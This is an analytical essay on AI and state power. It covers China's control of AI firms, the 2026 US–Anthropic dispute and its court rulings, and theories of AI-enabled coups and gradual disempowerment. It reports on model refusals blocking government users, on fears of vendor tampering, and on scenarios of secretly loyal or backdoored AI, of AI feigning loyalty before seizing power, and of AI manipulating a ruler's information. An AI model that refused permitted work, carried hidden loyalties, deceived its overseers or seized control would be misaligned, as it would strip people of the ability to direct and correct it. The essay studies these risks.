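China's rules on AI services that imitate human personalities took effect on 15 July 2026. The regulator's December 2025 draft would have made companies remind users to take a break after two hours and hand the conversation to a human if someone threatened suicide. It would also have banned content that endangers national security and required a security assessment of any service with a million registered users. Shortly before the rules took effect, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom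 agents. The break reminders and the suicide rule protect users, but even a government that cared only about its own safety would want to supervise a companion that millions of people confide in, because it could influence their politics.

The state also has direct influence over companies and their owners. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 per cent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of three directors. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in October 2020. The government then stopped his company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, and he was not seen in public for about three months. Beraja and colleagues write that he was detained, which the government has not confirmed. In February 2025 Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, were in the audience when President Xi Jinping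 met business leaders.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the American company Meta's purchase of Manus complied with China's export rules. Manus is an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. A ruler's main difficulty with an industry that owns little he can seize is that skilled people can take their knowledge elsewhere, and such measures make that harder.

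The Chinese government keeps AI companies subordinate, but within limits. The first draft of the 2023 Measures required everything a model generated to be true and accurate. No existing model could have met that condition, and the final version requires only effective steps to improve accuracy. The government needs these companies to compete with American ones, so it has a reason to avoid rules that would severely weaken them.

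### Can an autocrat trust the answers?

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may mislead the autocrats who rely on it. Democratic leaders learn about their mistakes from elections and a free press. An autocrat may hope to get the same information by using software to analyze social media and official statistics. But citizens hide their opinions and officials inflate their results, so a model trained on these records repeats their errors. If the ruler then acts on its output and punishes anyone who disagrees, the next data will be even less accurate.

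The argument extends an older one by the economist Ronald Wintrobe, who also used the name "dictator's dilemma". *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) explains that Wintrobe meant repression can leave an autocrat less secure because it reduces what he knows about discontent.

More data doesn't necessarily help a government learn how many people are unhappy. Suppose that 6 per cent of people in a city complain online. Perhaps 10 per cent are unhappy and most of them say so, or perhaps 60 per cent are unhappy and only one in ten dares to speak. The government couldn't tell which from the complaints alone, however much computing power it had.

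Some evidence supports each step of the argument. Wallace found that Chinese provinces reported economic growth that outpaced their electricity use in years when their leaders changed, which suggests that officials adjusted the figures when careers were at stake. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts (2021) found that language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, associated "democracy" with more negative words than software trained on the Chinese Wikipedia did. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang tested censorship software on Chinese data and found that it became less accurate the more repression there had already been. Adding more of the same data did not fix this, but adding data from freer countries helped.

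Nobody has yet shown that misleading output from a model led an autocrat to make a serious mistake. A government can also protect itself by training private models on uncensored material, which the exemption in the 2023 Measures seems to allow, and by letting newspapers report local trouble. Beraja and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese censors often leave news of local unrest alone, and that such reports help the central government monitor local officials.

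Farrell, Newman and Wallace are most convincing about software that estimates what people think. Their argument applies less to facial recognition, because people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions. Despite years of spending on surveillance, the government apparently failed to anticipate the protests, but police then used phone records and cameras to find some of the participants.

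### What gets blocked, licensed or bought

Autocrats have most reason to buy technology that gives officials information about citizens without helping citizens organise, and most reason to block technology that connects citizens through a company the government cannot punish. China blocked Twitter in July 2009, after riots in Xinjiang. The following month the Chinese company Sina launched Weibo, a very similar service, and the government let it grow into one of the country's largest. Both services let people spread news to strangers in seconds, but the government could make Sina delete a post and could not make Twitter do so.

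Licensing takes effort, so a government's choice also depends on how much the economy would gain. China employed thousands of people to police a network it considered essential to growth, while Cuba, with less to gain and less money for policing, kept most people offline. When a tool would shift power within the elite, as OGAS would have done, the ruler's preference may not determine whether it gets built, because he needs the people who would lose power to build it.

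Open-weight models are harder to classify as a threat to the government or a tool for it. The Chinese government can make DeepSeek censor its own app, but it can't control what other people do with copies of the model. Less than a month after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. The government still lets Chinese companies release such models. The models win users abroad, and most people in China still use registered apps rather than running a model themselves.

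## How has the United States government treated the AI companies it depends on?

The US government has less control over its frontier AI developers than the Chinese government has over its own. China can appoint a director of an AI company and tell its researchers not to travel, while the US buys from its developers and can restrict their exports. US treatment of one developer, Anthropic, changed direction several times in 15 months. The government gave the company a defence contract, declared it a threat to national security, took two of its models offline and then signed an AI safety accord with it.

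### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out most of what followed, and those facts are undisputed. The government cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

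Anthropic let military users do things with Claude that it forbade ordinary customers to do, including offensive cyber operations. Its terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person deciding that it should. Anthropic could not enforce these terms by technical means, because it couldn't see what the military typed into Claude and couldn't alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it.

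That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, and it told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

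In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his staff to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. The same month, Amodei published an essay that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and the press began covering the dispute. When the two men met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that his other suppliers had never raised them.

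He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would cut it off as a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

### The break

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. Departments that already relied on it had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which on its face barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to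 their military contracts.

The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. A day later Michael e-mailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

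Hegseth relied on two laws that let him exclude suppliers who pose certain risks to the department's computer systems. They are section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress first passed in 2010, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designation under the first law in a federal court in San Francisco and the designation under the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

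More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures would affect them. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026, while the contract was worth at most about $100 million a year. Even a loss of $2 billion would be at least about twenty times what Anthropic would lose in a year if the government only ended the contract.

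### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier, and the dispute was over the rest of the government's actions.

On free speech, Lin applied the usual test for retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that a contract negotiation involved no protected speech. Lin replied that the limits on the government's use of advanced AI are a matter of public concern, even when they come up in a negotiation. As evidence of motive, she cited Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic had shown arrogance and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's written statement that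 the risk grew as the company became more hostile in the press.

The government could still have won by proving that it would have given the same treatment to a company that refused quietly. Lin found no such proof. The two limits had applied for two years without anyone in the government calling them a security risk, and the label first came up after the quarrel became public. The government's lawyers also said that Anthropic might tamper with a model no matter what contract it signed. Lin took this to mean that the company could not have avoided the label by accepting the terms.

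That inference is open to question, because Hegseth had offered Anthropic that way out on 24 February. But his offer doesn't help the government much, because if a signature would have removed the danger, the department can hardly have been very worried about sabotage. Its best reply would be that a company willing to sign accepts the military's authority and is therefore less likely to tamper with its product.

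Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer, under a balancing test from Pickering v. Board of Education (1968). Lin held that the test did not apply because a customer has no power to forbid other companies from dealing with a supplier. She added that the government would lose even under the test, because it had offered no evidence that a ban at agencies with no role in national security would reduce the risk of sabotage.

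Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a hearing first. The label damaged its reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, and the government had no urgent reason to skip the hearing. A hearing would have been useful because Michael's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access an installed model and that the department tests each new model before using it. The government's lawyers stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might "poison" a future model in advance.

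Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never explained to Congress why milder measures would not work. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth used one by the man negotiating the contract. Lin concluded that the official reasons looked like a pretext. The ban on commercial dealings was the easiest point to decide, because the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it.

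Lin ruled for the government on a few points. She rejected the claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, largely because Anthropic had barely argued it. She also dismissed some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

Hegseth's threat to declare Anthropic essential is weaker evidence than she suggests. She thought he could not sincerely regard the company as a danger if he had just made that threat, but an ally can be both essential and dangerous, as in the guardianship dilemma. Michael's e-mail of 4 March is stronger evidence, because an official who thought a company likely to sabotage its software would not normally hurry to sign a contract for more of it.

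### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic lost the other case, which challenged its designation under the 2018 law. In April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" and were reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

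Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They relied on the fact that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

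The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On free speech, they found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. They left it to the president and the secretary of war to weigh the risks of using Claude against the risks of doing without it.

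Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Law & Crime reported that her bluntness surprised even Anthropic's lawyer. Republican presidents had nominated all three judges, and Trump had nominated the two in the majority.

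The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The two decisions are mostly compatible because the laws differ. Section 3252 concerns what an "adversary" might do, while the 2018 law concerns what "any person" might do and covers manipulating a product as well as sabotaging it. A well-meaning supplier could therefore fall under the 2018 law but not Section 3252.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day and after the same quarrel, but Lin found that the government had punished a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had acted over a contract term. They differ partly because the D.C. Circuit was judging one fairly narrow measure. Only Lin was reviewing the ban at every agency and the order to the military's business partners, the measures that look most like punishment.

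The judges also emphasised different facts about the model. Lin examined a set of refusals encountered by staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas focused on later versions, saying at a hearing in May that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today." He and Rao also suggested at the hearing that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lost trust in the vendor might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

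Lin answered that the department decides when to install a new version and can test it first. This is a good answer if the tests work. Testers who give Claude the tasks they plan to use it for will probably notice if it refuses to do them, but they are less likely to notice a change that shows up only in rare circumstances. Lin did not have to decide how good the tests were, because the government offered no evidence that they were inadequate.

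After both rulings, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other federal agencies can still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government kept working with Anthropic while fighting it in court. In April the company announced it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed officials at several agencies, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with the White House. The press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

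On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export-control directive that took two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. The issue was a technique for bypassing safeguards. Anthropic objected, and the models came back online on 1 July.

This export control worked immediately, unlike those on encryption in the 1990s. Anthropic had kept the models' weights private, so the government needed to instruct only one company.

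The directive looks more like an attempt to protect the public than the February measures do. It concerned a weakness that could let people misuse the models, and it lasted 19 days, whereas Trump and Hegseth had meant their bans to be permanent. A government that wanted to ruin Anthropic would have had little reason to let its products return so soon. But Anthropic was suing the government when officials issued the directive. The directive would be easier to defend if officials had applied a published standard to every developer, and much harder if a rival's model had the same weakness and stayed online.

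### The accord and the task forces

Four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reports that the companies promised to monitor what their models can do, set up internal teams for this, work with independent auditors and create an independent board to oversee the teams. Trump called the accord morally binding.

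In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in advanced AI. The Justice Department followed with its own task force in November. In early December the companies met officials to discuss next steps. They promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and the White House said they wanted the oversight board to meet by 31 January 2027.

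Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but it will be harder to check whether the auditors see anything important, since a company can hire an auditor on time and show him very little. It would be a better sign if the board published a finding that one of the companies disliked. The accord is also voluntary, so no court can enforce it, and a company that delays a profitable model because of an auditor's warning may lose customers to a rival that ignores its own auditor.

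On 30 November Amodei called for a much stronger measure, a government power to block the training and release of AI models. The request was consistent with his company's ongoing lawsuit against the government, in which Anthropic complained that officials had punished it without legal authority or a hearing. A statute could set a standard in advance, apply it to every developer and allow appeals.

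It would also give the government a greater power than any it had used against Anthropic. An official who wanted to punish a critic could declare the critic's next model unsafe, and judges would probably defer to the official on a technical question, as the D.C. Circuit did. Amodei's company would have to obey the rule, but it might also benefit, because a large developer can afford costly safety tests more easily than a newcomer can.

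### Purchasing, regulation or control?

Some of these acts were ordinary purchases, in which the government chose suppliers as any customer might. Others were safety regulation, which limits a technology to protect the public. Neither kind was suppression or subordination.

| Act | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contract of July 2025 | Ordinary purchasing | Either side could refuse |
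| Demand for all lawful uses | Ordinary purchasing, until Hegseth added threats | A buyer may set terms |
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Subordination | It would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms |
| Ban at every federal agency | Subordination | It punished a refusal, even where security was not at stake |
| Order to the military's business partners | Suppression | It could have crippled the company |
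| Supply-chain designations | Part purchasing, part subordination | They removed a product but also branded its maker a threat |
| Directive of 12 June | Safety regulation through brief suppression | It concerned a weakness in safeguards, and it ended |
| September accord | Voluntary safety regulation | The companies monitor themselves, with outside auditors |
| Super Intelligence Force | Possible subordination | An intelligence chief leads it, and its aim is to stay ahead |
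| Justice Department task force | Too early to classify | It depends on the cases it brings |

The designations are the hardest to classify. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, yet it welcomed such models from companies that accepted its terms. This suggests that it was mainly defending its authority over how the military uses AI. That motive is not simply selfish, because an elected government is supposed to control its armed forces.

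### The case for each side

A supplier that retains a say over lawful military operations has power that no voter gave it. Like Machiavelli's borrowed troops, a model that another organisation has trained to refuse certain orders is already under someone else's control. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

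Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. An officer under attack may not have time for that. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, swore that the company never wanted a role in operational decisions. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, she said the company had offered to state in the contract that the licence "does not grant or confer any right to control or veto" such decisions. That wording helps, but Anthropic would still have a veto in practice if an officer needed permission for a use that the contract forbade.

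The department could also justify dropping Claude even if it thought sabotage unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mission succeeds 90 per cent of the time with an untampered Claude and 89 per cent of the time with a rival's model. If tampering would make the mission fail, the department should switch once it thinks the chance of tampering is above about 1.1 per cent. The better the alternatives, the less suspicion it needs to justify switching, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers.

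This is a strong argument for removing Claude from military systems, which Anthropic had offered to help with. But it doesn't justify banning Claude at the housing regulator or forbidding a boot-maker to use it. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the Yale regulation blog Notice & Comment, points out that the department relied on a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels.

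The companies can reply that a promise to stay within the law is a weak limit, because the government interprets the law, often in secret, and Congress wrote much of it before AI could search the records of millions of people. They also know their own models' faults better than any customer. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told Lin's court that the measures would discourage the people best placed to understand the risks from debating them openly. Hegseth compared Anthropic unfavourably with suppliers who had never raised such concerns, but leaders who prefer suppliers that don't argue also get fewer warnings about problems.

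This reply is weaker as a defence of Anthropic's two limits in particular. A company can drop its own rules at any time, and Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions on military use during the negotiations. Its contract also does not restrain a competitor that accepts all lawful uses. A law against mass surveillance by AI would protect Americans better, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

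## Would AI free rulers from depending on other people?

Pete Hegseth could drop Claude because other companies were willing to sell him a model with fewer conditions. Rulers can rarely replace people so easily. A ruler who wants to use force at home needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out his orders and taxpayers who will pay for both, and any of them may refuse.

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals turned many Americans against Nixon, and he left office less than ten months later. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives this as an example of how people's reluctance to follow bad orders has limited power. Its other examples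 include employees who expose their companies and soldiers who refuse to join a coup.

Taxpayers and workers have a different kind of power over a ruler, because he needs what they produce. Carvalho writes that European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because riots and strikes threatened their safety and stopped their factories.

AI could in principle replace all these people. Armed drones and robots could do the work of soldiers. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could process files and issue decisions in place of officials who might leak or resign. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would lose less if its citizens stopped working.

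To estimate the size of such a workforce, Davidson and colleagues start with the largest AI company, which they expect to have enough chips by 2030 for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If an AI system needs as much computing as a brain to do a person's work, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies. Each would work 8,760 hours a year, nearly five times as many as the average American. The calculation assumes that AI can do the work. If it can, even the lowest figure is equivalent to about 5 million full-time workers, more than the civilian staff of the US federal government.

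A ruler who fears betrayal would want a loyal AI workforce even if it were no more capable than the people it replaced. Rulers face a trade-off between loyalty and competence because an able minister can hope to serve the next ruler. An AI system might avoid this trade-off by having the minister's judgement without that hope. Ottoman sultans wanted something similar from the janissaries, but could only isolate and train these soldiers, whereas an AI developer may be able to shape a system's aims directly.

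The ruler also wouldn't have to replace everyone. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small forces can win when the rest of the army stays out of the fight, so a partly automated army might be enough.

### From loyal machines to a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think AI could plausibly surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking by 2030 or 2035. They think one person or a small group could then use it to take over a state, even an established democracy.

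A head of state could free himself from depending on other people by using machines that are openly loyal to him. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The engineers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but do not settle which comes first when they conflict. Later he gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. A president could also replace civil servants who might refuse him with AI, and use it to watch opponents and enforce the law selectively. Governments already have many legal powers that they do not fully use because they lack the staff.

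AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone other than the person they appear to serve. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to arrange this is the head of an AI company who has replaced most of his researchers with AI. Without any human accomplice, he could have each generation of models build a hidden loyalty to him into the next, until the army bought weapons that one of these models had designed. Davidson and colleagues concede that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing.

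A few people might instead keep the best systems for themselves, perhaps citing security. This would matter most if AI took over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would then bring three years' worth of progress in four months. In that case, a company four months ahead of its rivals would have an advantage like ChatGPT's over GPT-2, a model from three years earlier that could barely write a coherent page. Its leaders could use the advantage to take control of other people's military systems, build weapons in secret, or plan a political campaign better than anyone else.

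Davidson and colleagues combine all of this in a fictional scenario. In 2030 the US government puts its AI development under one man, Nathan Reeves, who replaces his researchers with AI systems that follow only his instructions. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work, so he makes every later system secretly loyal to himself. When the president moves towards a war, robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state. Many readers might share his initial motive, and some real usurpers probably also started with motives that others would share.

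This scenario requires AI that will help whoever controls it break the law, and institutions that give it weapons or authority before anyone can check whom it obeys. It also requires one project to stay well ahead of the others, which is less certain. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that more than twenty groups have trained very expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before, and that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's level. They still expect rising costs and government pressure to reduce the number of leading projects.

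Most of their safeguards would make a ruler need other people's consent again:

- Developers should train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty, and should put similar limits into government contracts.
- Outside auditors should examine each model along with its training data and code, and developers should divide the work so that no executive can tamper with a model alone.
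- Armies should buy AI from several independent developers, and no single person should command enough machines to stage a coup.
- Legislators from every major party should know what the strongest systems can do, and governments should avoid a single national AI project unless other dangers make it necessary.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that some people seize power only when it is easy, and that a government cannot change a contract's terms on its own. The Anthropic dispute weakens the point about contracts, since the Pentagon responded to terms it disliked with threats and then a ban. An army has good reason to want a model that does not refuse lawful orders, but the easiest way to get one may be to buy a model that does not refuse unlawful orders either.

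Davidson and colleagues also appeal to the self-interest of the powerful. They argue that because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power with AI, everyone has a reason to support rules against doing so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues similarly that agreements to share power may be feasible only before AI begins to speed up research dramatically. But the heads of a few companies and governments can already guess that they would be among the winners. They may be more persuaded by Davidson and colleagues' point that a leader who acquires loyal machines sets a precedent for his successor. George Washington's decision not to seek a third term, for example, set a precedent that most later presidents followed until a constitutional amendment limited them to two terms.

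### An economy without workers

Even without a coup, rulers might gradually stop needing people, without anyone breaking the law. Carvalho argues that the rich and powerful have always depended on other people's labour. Even a feudal lord needed a steward to run his estate, a clerk to keep the accounts and a blacksmith, and custom obliged him to give something in return. Carvalho thinks AI and robots could end this mutual dependence between classes. Elites would then have no material reason to pay for public schools, hospitals or pensions, or for the universal basic income that many people expect to solve the problem of lost jobs.

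In one of his examples, a family owns a car factory and spends the profits on food, clothes and servants. The state taxes the company's profits, the workers' wages and the family's purchases. The family then converts the factory to make robots, which grow its food and clean its house. The family no longer buys or sells much, so the state has little to tax.

Carvalho mostly treats political and economic elites as one group, but this example shows why they might quarrel. The family has escaped taxation as well as its dependence on workers. A ruler in that economy would need the owners of the machines more than he ever needed any one group of taxpayers. Carvalho predicts that governments will lose income tax just as more people need benefits, and will have to strike a deal that gives AI companies a say in public spending.

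He calls the outcome a tail risk, meaning unlikely but very bad. His argument assumes that machines can do nearly all work, physical as well as mental, more cheaply than people. If electricians still had to keep the data centres running, they could strike. His more speculative assumption is that sympathy would not restrain the elite, because the rich would live apart from everyone else and stop identifying with them. Rival members of an elite might also keep seeking public support against one another, as politicians do now.

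In their series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. Governments that live on oil money do not need to tax their citizens much and often neglect them, a pattern economists call the resource curse. In an earlier essay of the same title, which the series replaced, Drago argued that AI as capable as people would resemble coal or oil more than the steam engine, because only very wealthy organisations could develop it and a few of them would control it.

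Some writers argue that states and companies have invested in people because educated, healthy workers produce more. Once AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, that investment would no longer pay, and powerful people would put their money into chips and energy instead. Citizens would then have less to bargain with when they ask for a share of the wealth.

Norway is a counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has saved much of the money in a public fund. Easy revenue does not ruin a country whose citizens already control the government. But Norway still needs its citizens as nurses, soldiers and tax officials, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government needed nobody. Drago and Laine's comparison with oil also assumes that control of AI stays concentrated. Cheap models that anyone could run would be less like oil. Carvalho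 agrees that such models would weaken the leading companies, but thinks they would not make the classes depend on each other again, since a rich family could replace its servants with robots no matter who made them.

### Steering public opinion

A ruler might also still need public support but find it cheaper to produce. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models an elite that wants one of two policies, depending on circumstances that change randomly from one period to the next. The elite can enact a policy only if at least half the public agrees. It can pay to shift public opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

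Let p be the share of the public that supports policy 1, H the elite's gain from getting its way, and c(x) the cost of shifting opinion by x. In the last period, the elite shifts opinion just as far as one half if that costs less than H, and otherwise gives up. In earlier periods it also has to prepare for a change of mind. Kunievsky proves that if it moves opinion from p to p′, then

|p′ − ½| ≤ |p − ½|.

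In other words, the elite may leave opinion alone or push it towards an even split, but never pushes it towards agreement.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are two periods that matter equally, H is 1, c(x) is 25x², and the elite is equally likely to want either policy in the second period. It now wants policy 1, which 70 per cent of the public already supports, so it could do nothing. But if it later wants policy 2, it will have to shift opinion by 20 points, which would cost 1, as much as it would gain. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.5. Lowering support to about 63 per cent now would cost 0.11 immediately and an expected 0.22 later, or 0.33 in all, so the elite does better by making its current policy less popular.

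Lower persuasion costs also lead the elite to weaken stronger public agreement. If 90 per cent of the public supports policy 1, the elite initially leaves opinion alone because breaking up the consensus would cost too much. If AI then cuts the cost of persuasion by four-fifths, to 5x², the elite lowers support to about 77 per cent.

Kunievsky calls this polarisation, meaning only that opinion is close to evenly split, whether or not people hate each other. He doesn't assume that the elite is selfish. When two opposed elites take turns in power, each may instead try to build a majority large enough to be hard to reverse, because the next government could easily win back an evenly split public.

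All this assumes that shifting opinion costs an elite the same in either direction, and that people do not become harder to persuade once they know an elite is trying to persuade them. The version with one elite also assumes that nobody else is trying to persuade them. Kunievsky's elite depends on the public in a way that Carvalho's does not. A ruler with an obedient robot army would have little reason to pay for majority support, so a ruler who does pay for it presumably still fears what people would do without it.

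### Who would control the ruler?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that autocrats are the easiest rulers for an AI to capture. His example is Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what news reached him. Harari writes that this control made Sejanus the real centre of power. An AI system that sorted an autocrat's information would be in the same position. It would need to learn to manipulate only one person, while in a democracy it would also have to deal with the legislature, the courts and the press.

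Harari imagines a security system that tells a dictator his defence minister is about to assassinate him and asks for permission to kill the minister first. If the dictator refuses, the minister may kill him. If he agrees, he has let the system decide whom he can trust, and it can make the same decision about the next minister.

But Tiberius escaped. According to the historian Josephus, his sister-in-law Antonia sent him a warning through a slave she trusted. Tiberius then secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and sent the Senate a long letter that closed by denouncing Sejanus, who was executed the same day. To do this, he needed a source of news that Sejanus did not control and soldiers who would obey someone else. An autocrat would lack both if a single AI system ran his correspondence and his army, but he might keep them by using several independent systems.

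Harari's argument depends on the AI having a reason to manipulate the ruler, whether its own or its maker's. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a ruler could lose power without being manipulated. Governments come to rely on advanced AI for their most important operations, and political power passes to the companies that control it, even if nobody intended this. The ruler then depends on one supplier instead of thousands of subordinates. He still faces the guardianship dilemma, but with fewer guardians, which may be worse for him because he can no longer play them off against each other.

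Plotters would run a similar risk. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a person who tries to seize power with AI makes it very easy for the AI to take power for itself, because the plotter has to trust it with the coup and cannot easily use other people to keep it under control. Davidson and colleagues accept that a coup might succeed with systems that only pretended to be loyal, and that its leader would stay in charge until the systems turned on him.

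Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even the people at the top may lose influence without any coup or treachery. They expect people to lose control over the economy, the state and other systems step by step as AI becomes better than human experts at running them. They cite earlier work by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who describe companies handing over control because automated firms work faster and prefer to deal with each other. The same pressure would apply to governments. Suppose that a state's AI systems propose 1,000 decisions a day and its leader has time to study 20. If he holds up the other 980, his government will act more slowly than a rival state that approves all of its AI's proposals. If he approves them unread, he is deciding only about 2 per cent of what he signs.

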